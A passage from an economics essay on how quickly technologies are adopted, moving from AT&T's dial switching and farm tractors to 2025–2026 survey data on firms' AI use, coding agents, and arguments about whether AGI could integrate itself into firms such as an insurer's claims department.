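But some small independent companies had used Strowger's machines long before that, especially in rural places where they could not staff a switchboard all night. The machines did not meet AT&T's needs, partly because the company had built its whole business around operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who were lost. To replace operators, AT&T needed new handsets, new directories and sometimes new buildings. It also had to teach customers to dial, persuade sceptical local managers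 and get regulators to approve new prices. Callers in big cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and they could not dial the name until someone thought of printing letters beside the numbers on the dial.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such links can block the adoption of a machine that works. Suppose switching a call and billing for it together cost 100 cents before any savings. Each task done by machine saves 10 cents, and doing both tasks the same way, by hand or by machine, saves another 15 because they fit together.

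| Switching | Billing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | By hand | 85 cents |
| Machine | By hand | 90 cents |
| Machine | Machine | 65 cents |

Automating only the switching raises the cost, even if the machine is free. Automating both makes each call much cheaper, but the company has to pay to change both, and AT&T had many more than two to change. The model implies that a firm may do nothing for years and then change a great deal at once, much like the firms in Demirer and colleagues' theory of task chains.

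These links explain the slow start better than they explain the sixty years that followed, because by the 1920s AT&T had a procedure it could repeat in one town after another. The remaining delay was mostly due to the small size of many communities. Machines saved the most where the number of possible connections was enormous, and a great many Americans lived in places with far fewer. Dial service covered 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. By that year, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500. Catalina had about 2,000 residents when it finally got dial telephones. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the work, but Feigenbaum and Gross consider them too short to explain the lag.

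Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that competition would have made AT&T, a regulated monopoly, automate faster. Regulation rewarded investment in equipment, and rivals would have split the market, leaving each with less to gain from automating. They also note that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of competition.

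### Tractors and the case against friction

Economists often treat slow adoption of a technology as evidence of "frictions", meaning obstacles such as habit, poor information and the cost of reorganising. The tractor was a standard example. American farmers began buying tractors in the 1910s but did not buy them in large numbers until the 1940s, although the price had been about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s. One earlier study concluded that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but had not.

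Manuelli and Seshadri argue that most farmers were right to wait to buy tractors. They estimate that the average quality of tractors more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm labour was also cheap. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled in the 1940s. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so they became expensive to use only when wages rose.

To test this, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model with no frictions. Its farmers can rent any machine or animal for as long as they like, and they choose the cheapest mix each year. Given actual prices, wages and tractor quality from 1910 to 1960, the model closely reproduces the slow spread of the tractor. If wages stay at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s, and if quality stays at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few. If the first tractors had been as good as those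 at the end of the period, the model's farmers would have bought them much sooner than real farmers did. The idea that farmers were slow to adopt tractors came from overlooking this improvement in quality.

The fit is less impressive than it looks. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's settings to match the number of tractors in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests the model. They also smoothed prices over five years, which they admit partly stands in for the costs of adjusting. After 1940, horses disappear much faster in the model than they did on real farms, perhaps because farmers who already owned healthy horses had little reason to stop using them. The model also takes the slow improvement of tractors as given. If manufacturers were slow to improve them for organisational reasons, friction still delayed adoption, but it arose at the manufacturers rather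 than on farms.

Still, the tractor shows why counting from the date of invention can mislead. In the terms used earlier for AI, the tractor crossed the technical threshold by 1910, but on many farms it crossed the economic threshold only decades later. Tractors were not yet worth having on those farms in the years between, so those years should not count as a delay in adoption.

### What a lag consists of

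The cases suggest seven things that can hold up a technology, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

| Part of the lag | Where it appears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product not good enough | Early tractors, AT&T's first trials, corn bred for another region | Strong |
| Too expensive for the gain | Small telephone exchanges, tractors while wages were low, hybrid seed on dry land | Strong |
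| Complementary investment | Telephone handsets and directories, motors for each machine | Strong for telephones |
| Reorganisation | Telephone exchanges, factory layouts | Strong for telephones, disputed for factories |
| Skills and trust | Farmers' trial plots, customers learning to dial | Moderate, and usually a matter of years |
| Law | Regulators' approval of telephone prices | Weak |
| Replacing old capital | Farm horses, steam-powered factories | Moderate |

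The evidence on how law affects the spread of technology is weak, mainly because economists have studied cases where no licence was needed, such as planting corn or driving a tractor on a farm. These cases are a poor guide for insurers or hospitals, where the law may require a person to make or answer for a decision.

Reorganisation matters only for some technologies. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that hybrid corn, vaccines and antibiotics spread quickly because people could use them without changing much else. They contrast these with the barcode scanner, which shops could not make full use of until they had new inventory software and suppliers had put barcodes on their packaging. AI can be either kind. A model that flags suspicious payments fits into a bank's existing process, but one that settles insurance claims on its own changes what the insurer's staff, auditors and customers do.

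The total delay equals the sum of its parts only if they happen one after another. If they overlap, a better technology that removes one part may save less time than that part took. Suppose an insurer needs three years to reorganise its files and five to get a regulator's approval. If it can do both at once, it waits five years, and software that reorganised the files overnight would save no time. If the regulator will only examine the finished system, the insurer waits eight years and the software saves three. Some of AT&T's steps overlapped and others had to wait. It ran laboratory work and field trials side by side for years, but it could not convert an exchange until the customers had their new telephones.

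### What history can say about AGI

Histories of adoption mostly cover technologies that succeeded. Economists studied the tractor because farmers eventually bought it, and average adoption lags leave out machines that never caught on. The averages are therefore too optimistic for a new technology whose success is uncertain. This matters less for AGI, since anything that meets the definition would be useful to somebody.

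The most recent cases may also be better guides than the famous ones. 4G probably spread quickly because phone companies already had masts, customers and billing systems from 3G. AGI would likewise reach many firms through accounts and software they already use for weaker models, so some of the complementary investment would already be in place. But 4G did not take over anyone's job, so it avoided most of the obstacles that delayed AT&T.

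A more basic difference is that none of these technologies could do any of the work of improving it or fitting it into a business. AT&T's engineers spent decades doing that work for telephone switches. AGI might do much of it, though customers would still have to accept the result and regulators would still have to approve it. Small exchanges, however, went without dial telephones for so long because the savings were small, so better engineering would have helped them only by making the switches cheaper.

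## How quickly firms have taken up AI so far

American firms are adopting AI faster than they adopted most earlier technologies, but they use it for a small part of their work. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the results. The share rose faster after April, but it did not suddenly accelerate in any one month.

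Later in October the Bureau changed its question again. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that, because of an executive order, the survey now asks firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The first two surveys with the new wording gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name does not seem to have confused many people. Low response is a bigger worry. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only about 10% of firms answered the Bureau's extra questions on AI in the winter of 2025–26, and those that did may not be typical.

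The S-curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn allows a rough comparison between AI and older technologies. If every firm eventually uses AI, the rise in the share of firms using it from 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months implies a speed $b$ of about 0.5. At that speed, the share would take about nine years to go from 10% to 90%, which is within the range for hybrid corn and faster than for most older innovations. But this estimate is based on less than eleven months of data, and it tracks the number of firms using AI rather than the work they do with it.

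Firms have predicted their own adoption of AI fairly well. In the winter of 2025–26, about 22% of them expected to be using it within six months, and 21.7% were using it at the end of June. The Federal Reserve found a similar match in the first half of 2025. A rush to adopt might therefore appear in firms' plans before it appears in their use, at least while AI improves at a pace they are used to.

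Adoption is highest among large firms. About 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 21% of those with five to nine employees and 23% of those with one to four. Adoption also varies by industry. In May 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau put the share at 40% in the information sector, 34% in finance and insurance, and 14% in retail.

Other sources give much higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, a payments company whose customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two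 thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

### Hours of work

Surveys of workers can measure how long people use AI as well as whether they use it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives three narrower measures from the same survey.

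| Measure | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

People who used AI in a given week used it for roughly a sixth of their working time, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week.

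The time savings are self-reported, and other researchers estimate smaller ones. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) estimates that AI cut working time by 3.8% among people who had used it in the past week, or 1.4% across the whole workforce. About half of the users saved almost no time, a small group cut their hours by more than 20%, and some reported that AI made their work take longer.

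Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe American adoption as "widespread but shallow" in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did, and which of those they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI. But the share of people doing a task who used AI for it never exceeded 70%, and it exceeded 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks.

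People who do nearly the same work differ greatly in whether they use AI for it. According to a column by the researchers for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), age, education and sex explain little of this difference, while experience with AI explains more. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. This may be because the people with the most use for AI started using it first. But if experience itself leads people to use AI more, AI will take on more work over the next few years even if the models stop improving, because many users are still new to it.

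### Why one estimate is so low

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimated that people use AI in 1.4% of all task instances in the economy. They multiplied their estimates of the share of tasks that AI affects (14%) and the share of instances of those tasks in which people use it (10%). The 14% comes from Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of observed exposure, which averages 22% in office, sales and professional occupations and 1% in the rest.

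The 10% is a judgement that starts from the two Census adoption rates for late 2025 given earlier, 18% and 32%, and from the 23% of firms where workers used generative AI for their own tasks. Korinek and colleagues argue that all these percentages are too high to use as the share of instances, because firms that adopt AI use it for only a few tasks, and only some of the time on those. For example, if a third of insurers use AI, and each uses it for a third of its claim summaries, AI is used for only about 11% of summaries.

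But workers in the Bick survey reported using AI in 6.3% of their hours, more than four times the 1.4% figure. The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. Observed exposure gives a task half weight when people use AI only to help with it, and no weight when they rarely use AI for it. The survey counts all the time workers spend using generative AI, whatever they use it for. Korinek and colleagues call the 14% conservative, and the true share may well be higher than 1.4%. Any error in these numbers would affect all three of their scenarios for 2030, which start from them.

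Bick and colleagues also doubt measures based on records of conversations with chatbots, including observed exposure. Classifiers sort the conversations into tasks, usually without knowing the user's job, and tend to choose generic tasks. In one study of ChatGPT, more than 15% of conversations were classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this as a task. Most people who edit do it as part of another task, such as preparing a legal document. Errors like this could make some occupations look much more exposed than they are, but their effect on the 14% average is harder to guess.

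### Effects on jobs and output

Nearly all firms report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. The Census Bureau asked firms about this in the winter of 2023–24 and again two years later. In the second survey, 2.3% of firms reported that AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% that it had reduced it, and 95.7% that it had had no effect. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that these shares had barely changed since the first survey, even though far more firms were using AI. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. They expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5% increase.

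Few firms have cut jobs because of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms were more likely to report job losses from AI if they used it in more business functions and invested more in changing their operations. After accounting for those two factors, the study found no clear link between job losses and workers' use of AI for their own tasks. The finding is a correlation, but it resembles the history of AT&T, which could replace its telephone operators only after it had changed the system around them.

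Studies of individual workers have mostly found small effects too. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to chatbots and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either by 2024. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compared Americans in the most exposed quarter of occupations with workers whose jobs had no observed exposure. The gap in unemployment between the two groups had hardly changed since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The researchers estimate their method would have detected an increase in the gap of about one percentage point.

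Some evidence suggests that young people are finding it harder to get jobs in occupations exposed to AI. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started such jobs was 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. They found no such fall among older workers. In payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 6 to 16% fall in employment among people of the same age in exposed occupations, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. Firms can hire less without laying anyone off, so this might not show up in unemployment figures for some time. Some young people may also have stayed in education or taken other jobs.

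So far, spending on AI has had a clearer effect on output than using it has. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is modest for such a large investment boom because most of the money goes on imports. The accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman considers the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

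This may be compatible with the 2.2% of work hours that people say AI saves them. If they had spent all those hours on equally productive work, output would be about 2% higher. But workers may overestimate the savings or use some of the time to rest. A 2% gain spread over several years would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in productivity, especially if firms are still in the early dip of the J-curve.

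### Coding agents

Programming is the closest thing so far to a test of what happens when AI crosses a threshold. A coding agent can read a company's code, change it, run the program and fix its own errors with little supervision. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company reported that its best model that month scored 62% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real bugs in open-source software, and that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81% in November. Models released between the two had intermediate scores. Gradual progress like this could take an agent from failing at most long jobs to finishing most of them, as with the 20-step job described earlier.

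People also began to delegate more, partly because the product had changed. In mid-2025 most use of Claude was conversation, according to the June 2026 Economic Index by Anthropic (2026). A year later, a growing share of sessions were long tasks that Claude carried out as an agent. In the index, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human instruction.

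Users of Claude Code left more of the decisions to the AI even when the model was the same, so a better model cannot be the whole explanation. The people who choose Claude Code may also be those who like to delegate. People who used Claude through the chat website did not delegate more over time. Collaborative use made up 52% of their conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. A laboratory could therefore cross a capability threshold and see little change in how people work until it also built a product that let them hand over whole jobs.

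In surveys, programmers and other computing workers reported little change in their use of AI during 2025 and then a steep rise. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that they used AI in 9.2% of their work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 9.7% a year later. The share then rose to 11.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 15.1% in the second. If the figures are right, use grew by more than half within six months of the November models.

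The survey covers about 5,000 people each quarter, of whom perhaps 150 work in computing, so some of the rise could be chance. The share had also reached 11.9% in the spring of 2025 before it fell back. But the figure could understate the growth in what agents do, because the survey asks how long people actively used AI. A programmer who spends five minutes instructing an agent and then leaves it to work for three hours might report only the five minutes.

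AI labs' revenue grew much faster. OpenAI and Anthropic together ended 2025 with annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of roughly $30 billion. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the total at $100 billion by July 2026. Coding accounts for only part of this. Agents also use far more computing than chatbots, so revenue can triple even if the number of users grows much less.

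Employment of young programmers fell too early for coding agents to be the main cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Claude Code, a coding agent, had been out for only five months by then. Chatbots may have contributed, but technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose.

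AI uptake looks more like a steep rise over several quarters than a jump. AI test scores improved throughout 2025, while the hours programmers spent with AI and customers' spending on it rose most sharply in 2026, an extremely short lag by historical standards. Even so, people in computing jobs reported using AI in only about 15% of their working hours in the spring of 2026.

### The hobbyists who rebuilt video games

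Some hobbyists took up coding agents with almost no delay. Video game companies usually keep their games' source code, the version that programmers can read and change, private. Volunteers have long tried to reconstruct it from finished games, a process called decompilation, which could take a team years for a single game. By October 2026, they were using AI for much of this work, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026).

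Decompilation suits AI agents because a computer can check the result, as TechSpot explains in *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026). An agent can write source code, compile it, compare the result with the original game and try again if the two differ. It can repeat this thousands of times without a person checking the work. The hobbyists also had no managers to persuade, customers to reassure or old systems to replace, and they went ahead even though the copyright position was unclear.

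The change was hard on the volunteers. On October 15 the website decomp.dev, a hub for these projects, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

The hobbyists' experience is good evidence that people can adopt a new capability within months when a machine can check the work and no organisation has to change. It doesn't show which condition mattered more, because the hobbyists had both. An insurer that used AI to decide claims would have neither. There is no original to compare a claims decision with, and the insurer might discover a mistake only when a customer complained months later.

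### Why software may be untypical

Professional programmers share some of the hobbyists' advantages. They can often test code by running it, and many can install an agent themselves and work out why it fails. Few need a licence to do their jobs. Most people who build AI are programmers, so they quickly notice when a coding agent is annoying to use.

Adoption in other occupations suggests that these advantages matter. Common measures of exposure to AI predict that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use it, but only 16.8% do, according to Equitable Growth. Privacy rules may hold these workers back, because they handle sensitive records. Among computer and information research scientists, 87% use AI. Workers who can decide how to do their jobs often use AI more than the exposure measures predict. For example, 71% of special education teachers use it, about twice the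 predicted rate.

Legal rules and the need for checking can also keep firms from using AI for easy tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorising drug refills for pharmacies. A language model could in theory speed this up a great deal, but they have not observed Claude doing it.

AI is also used heavily outside software. Customer service representatives rank second on Massenkoff and McCrory's list of exposed occupations, behind computer programmers, and data entry keyers are also near the top, with 67% of their work covered. Firms increasingly automate customer service by connecting Claude to their systems. An insurer might therefore hand its telephone enquiries and data entry to AI almost as quickly as a software company adopts a coding agent, but still take years to let AI decide a disputed claim.

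## Would AGI speed up its own adoption?

An insurer might trust AI with disputed claims sooner if the AI itself could do most of the work of earning that trust. People who expect AGI to spread quickly make a general argument of this kind, with four premises:

1. Most of the delay in adopting AI today comes from what the models cannot do and from the labour of fitting them into a firm.
2. AGI would have the missing abilities and could do the fitting-in itself.
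3. Firms that stand to gain would let it.
4. There would be enough of it, at a low enough price.

If all four premises are true, firms would adopt AGI far faster than they adopted electric motors or automatic telephone exchanges. Most of the published argument is about premises 1 and 2, which concern what AGI could do inside a firm. Premise 3 depends on competition between firms, and premise 4 depends on the law and the supply of computing power.

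A lot depends on the word "most" in premise 1. Suppose that adoption would take $T$ years without AGI, that the steps follow one another, and that a share $f$ of the time goes on work AGI could do almost instantly. The remaining delay is

$$(1 - f)\,T$$

If $T$ is ten years and $f$ is 80%, two years of delay remain. If $f$ is 50%, five years remain, and a more intelligent AI would not shorten that delay. AGI would speed up its own adoption in both cases, but a five-year delay is not much shorter than some past delays.

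### Where the argument comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early version of this argument in 2024, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness*. It compares GPT-4 to a clever employee who arrived five minutes ago and has not read the company's documents or talked to anyone. The same employee would be quite useful after a month. Aschenbrenner expected developers to close this gap, and so produce the drop-in worker, by letting models absorb a firm's documents, work on a problem for weeks rather than minutes, and use a computer as a person does.

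Aschenbrenner also predicted a "sonic boom" in AI's commercial effects. Firms have to do a lot of tedious work before a weaker model is useful, and better models may arrive before they finish. Suppose the insurer starts a three-year project in 2027 to build its claims process around that year's model, and a drop-in worker goes on sale in 2029. The insurer has gained almost nothing from the older model by then, so nearly all the benefit of AI comes at once. On this view, slow adoption before AGI is no evidence of slow adoption afterwards, which makes the view hard to test in advance.

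The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) put the case more bluntly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He called it "cope", a comforting excuse, to blame AI's limited use outside coding on the time technologies take to spread. He argued that the models lacked the necessary abilities, above all the ability to learn on the job. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and training a model for every small task in every laboratory would not be worthwhile. In his view, people are valuable because they pick up such tasks without special training.

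Patel also argued that firms would spend trillions of dollars on AI that could replace knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions a year. Patel put the AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below those wages. Three would have been closer, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025. That revenue had more than tripled by the following July as coding agents improved, roughly as one would expect if ability were the main constraint. But most of the gap remains, and it's impossible to tell from low revenue alone whether customers are waiting for better models or are slow to use the ones they have.

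In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander argues that AGI could do some of the work of integrating itself into a firm. Firms that adopted computers had to hire technical staff and security experts and buy specialist software. With AGI, he suggests, a firm could sign a contract one day and have the AI start connecting itself to the firm's systems the next. The AI could even plan the training of the human staff.

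Yet Alexander gives only a 25% chance that the diffusion gap will last less than three years. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in them. He halves that figure because AI has spread faster than computers had at the same stage. He attributes much of the chance of a gap longer than three years to regulation, and almost all the chance of one longer than ten. He also expects AI to surpass the best human experts before human-level AI has finished spreading. If so, the slower firms would adopt AI that is much better than the first AGI at fitting itself into a firm.

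In December 2025 Patel expected AGI in a decade or two, but he has since moved his forecast earlier. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because AI has improved so fast at mathematics. His explanation of slow adoption did not change. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said that current models were still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve a famous mathematical problem but could not be his video editor. If missing ability causes nearly all the delay in adoption, AGI arriving a year sooner would bring automation forward by about a year.

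### An AI new hire in a claims department

Suppose the insurer adopts AGI to settle claims. The AGI would first have to read the records, which might include ten years of claim files, the policy documents and the staff's messages. Patel expects AI to read a company's entire messages and shared files in minutes. Some of the insurer's files may be in an old database that no other software can read, but AGI could write the software to extract them. This step would take days instead of months.

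Next, the AI has to learn the firm's unwritten rules. Experienced adjusters may know that a certain garage inflates its bills, or that the head of claims wants to hear about any flood damage before the firm pays. The AI could probably spot the garage from past payments, but it might have to ask about the flood rule, or break it once and be corrected. It could interview all the adjusters on the same afternoon, and once one copy had learned a rule, every copy could know it. But people answer questions at their own speed, and adjusters who expect the AI to replace them may not be very helpful.

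The AI then needs access rights, such as permission to open medical reports and send payments. Microsoft's *AI at Work* distinguishes needless bureaucracy from what firms need before AI agents can work at scale, including identities, permissions and a record of what each agent did and why. Microsoft sells such tools, so it has an interest in saying this, but an insurer is unlikely to let an agent make payments without them. AGI could build the system and draft the security review. Someone with authority still has to approve the system, and may hesitate longer if it is very capable, since it could do more damage.

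The insurer will want to check the AI's decisions before relying on it. If the AI settles 300 claims with no serious mistakes, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the AI makes serious mistakes on fewer than 1% of similar claims. In general, showing at that confidence that the rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ claims without a serious mistake. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 claims, or three months of claims for an insurer that handles 10,000 a month. At ten minutes each, people would need 5,000 hours to check them.

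The insurer could save time by running the AI on old claims over a weekend. But the files record what adjusters decided, which was not always right, so someone would have to investigate each case where the AI disagreed. A test on old records can also mislead. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's work, recounts their example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. AGI might well have detected its own poor performance, which the sepsis tool could not do. But some mistakes in claims come to light only when a customer complains or goes to court, and a more intelligent system would not make that happen sooner.

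AI does have one great advantage over people at this stage. Patel points out that employers find it hard to tell good applicants from bad ones, and that hiring a bad one is expensive. An insurer can learn little about the next applicant from a good adjuster's record, but a thousand copies of one model share a single record. If 50 insurers used the same model and pooled their results, they could collect evidence 50 times as fast. However, every copy would also have the same faults.

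Finally, somebody has to take responsibility for the decisions. The insurer is already responsible to its customers for its employees' mistakes, so making it responsible for an AI's mistakes may not require a new law. But its directors have to accept the risk, and they may want a named person to approve large payments.

The durations below are invented, but they show how the savings might fall.

| Step | Skilled project team, no AGI | With AGI | What takes the remaining time |
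|---|---|---|---|
| Read the records and connect the software | 9 months | 1 month | Old systems, tests |
| Learn the unwritten rules | 4 months | 1 month | Staff answering questions |
| Get access rights | 3 months | 2 months | Managers' approval |
| Pass checks on live claims | 6 months | 4 months | Waiting for complaints and disputes |
| Agree who is responsible | 4 months | 4 months | Directors and lawyers |
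| Total | 26 months | 12 months | |

AGI saves 14 months in this example, 11 of them in the first two steps. Access, checking and responsibility take up ten of the 12 remaining months, so an even more intelligent system would save little more. Adoption in the next department would be faster, because the directors would have settled the principle and the AI would have a track record at the firm.

### Is missing ability the main cause of delay?

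There is good evidence that some firms have been slow to adopt AI because it did not help them enough. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without, though they thought the tools had made them 20% faster. In another experiment, consultants at Boston Consulting Group did more and better work with GPT-4 on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. Firms that held off on these tools may have been as sensible as the farmers who waited for a better tractor. Programmers' use of AI then rose steeply within a few months after stronger coding models came out.

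But people leave AI out of some work it could already do, such as authorising drug refills or some of what medical secretaries do, probably because of privacy rules or the need for somebody's approval.

Narayanan and Kapoor think causes like these matter most. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summed up their view as "Adoption happens at human speed". They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations change their structures and rules to suit. The later stages also feed back into the earlier ones, because developers learn what to fix from how people use the products. Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after three hours of playing against itself, while Waymo's cars had been in development for about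 20 years and had to improve through field trials.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this feedback, developers could not build an AGI that handled insurance claims well without first learning from years of use at insurers. Much of the adoption would therefore happen before AGI. Even on their view, widespread automation might follow AGI quite quickly, but only because AGI had come late.

Premise 1 seems about half right for the insurer's work as a whole. Better models would probably remove most of the delay in data entry, correspondence and simple claims, where the firm can check results cheaply and few rules require a person. They would remove much less of the delay in disputed claims, although integration would take less labour there too.

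### Rules that nobody wrote down

One objection to the premise that AGI could fit itself into a firm is based on how organisations work. Ethan Mollick describes it in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (2025), an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. The essay recounts a study by Ruthanne Huising of teams that mapped how their own companies really operated. The teams found processes whose output nobody used, duplicated work and semi-official ways of getting things done. An old theory compares organisations to garbage cans, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers meet more or less by chance.

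Conventional automation needs clear rules and defined processes, but firms like these have few of either. Mollick says this is why employees use AI informally for their own work while their employers struggle to use it across the company. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that developers cannot train a model in advance on much of what an organisation knows, because it is not written down.

Mollick also gives the opposing argument, based on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson". AI researchers have repeatedly done worse by building human knowledge into a system than by giving a general method more computing power. Chess programmers spent decades writing down principles of good play, and then AlphaZero beat people without using any of them. The same might be true of office work. An insurer that could recognise a well-settled claim could train AI on good and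 bad results and let it work out for itself how to settle claims, without anyone mapping the insurer's processes.

Mollick asked two AI agents to chart how the best chess computers and the best human players had improved. One, Manus, followed detailed instructions that its developers had written by hand. OpenAI had trained the other, ChatGPT agent, by rewarding good results. ChatGPT agent found better sources, and when he asked for a spreadsheet, its version worked while the one from Manus had errors. The comparison covers only one task, and Mollick leaves open whether organisations are the kind of problem that training on results can solve.

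The bitter lesson may apply less well to insurance claims than to chess, because people agree on what counts as winning at chess. An insurer wants to pay valid claims quickly, refuse fraudulent ones, keep its customers and stay out of court, and it has probably never written down how to trade these goals off against each other. Some of the unwritten rules define what counts as a good result. Narayanan and Kapoor expect specifying what AI should do, and supervising it, to become a larger part of people's jobs as AI takes over the rest.

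Some of the mess may also be useful. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain in *AI as Social Technology* that writers on AGI expect it to dissolve "the dross and cruft of human institutions". The insurer began requiring a second signature on large payments after a fraud, but a newcomer might see the rule as only a delay. A good human manager would ask why the rule existed before removing it. AGI should be able to ask too, but it would then have to wait for the answer.

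Current models are bad at learning a firm's unwritten rules. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, did badly with Epoch AI's house style for charts. But those who expect fast adoption can fairly reply that a system that fails to learn a firm's style from examples is not yet AGI. Patel defines AGI as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and by that standard AGI could learn a firm's unwritten rules almost by definition.

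The strict definition, however, turns some of the delay after AGI into delay before it. Suppose a laboratory builds a system in 2029 that can do any office task given full instructions, and in 2034 builds one that can learn a firm's habits unaided. The insurer automates its claims on the same date either way, but the lag after AGI is five years longer if the 2029 system counts as AGI than if only the 2034 system does. Narayanan and Kapoor have often discussed systems of the 2029 kind, while Patel means the 2034 kind, so part of their disagreement is about when to start counting.

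### Skilled immigrants

Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who compares AGI to skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants. Byrnes says people who expect new technologies to take decades to spread should ask how such immigrants manage to join an economy at once. Employers don't redesign their businesses for them. The immigrants read, ask questions, watch their colleagues and work out where they could be useful, and Byrnes says AGI could do all of that too. On this view electricity is the wrong precedent, because people had to work out where to use motors in a factory.

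The comparison is a good reason not to apply the electricity figures to AGI without further argument. It also shows that a firm can add a great deal of intelligence without reorganising, provided the newcomers adapt to the firm. But immigrants do not always fit in at once. Foreign-trained doctors, however good, have usually had to repeat years of supervised training before practising in the United States. Employers also have far more experience of how people fail than of how AGI would.

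A more serious problem is that the comparison with a new hire works only for one newcomer at a time. A claims department of 100 can absorb a new adjuster because the other 99 know the job, can check the newcomer's work and will notice mistakes. If AI replaces half of them, the department loses many of the people who would have supervised it. Alexander's diffusion gap ends only when AI does half of all knowledge work, so an easy first hire is weak evidence of how long the fiftieth will take.

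Even a perfect drop-in worker might spread slowly if firms only used it to fill vacancies. Suppose a fifth of the insurer's staff leave each year and AI takes every vacant job. After three years people would hold $0.8^3$, or about half, of the jobs. If every employer did the same, people would have no other jobs to move to and would stop resigning. Adoption would then slow to roughly the rate of retirement, unless firms laid people off. So a diffusion gap of under three years probably requires either large layoffs or new firms that grow very quickly.

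### Firms built around AI

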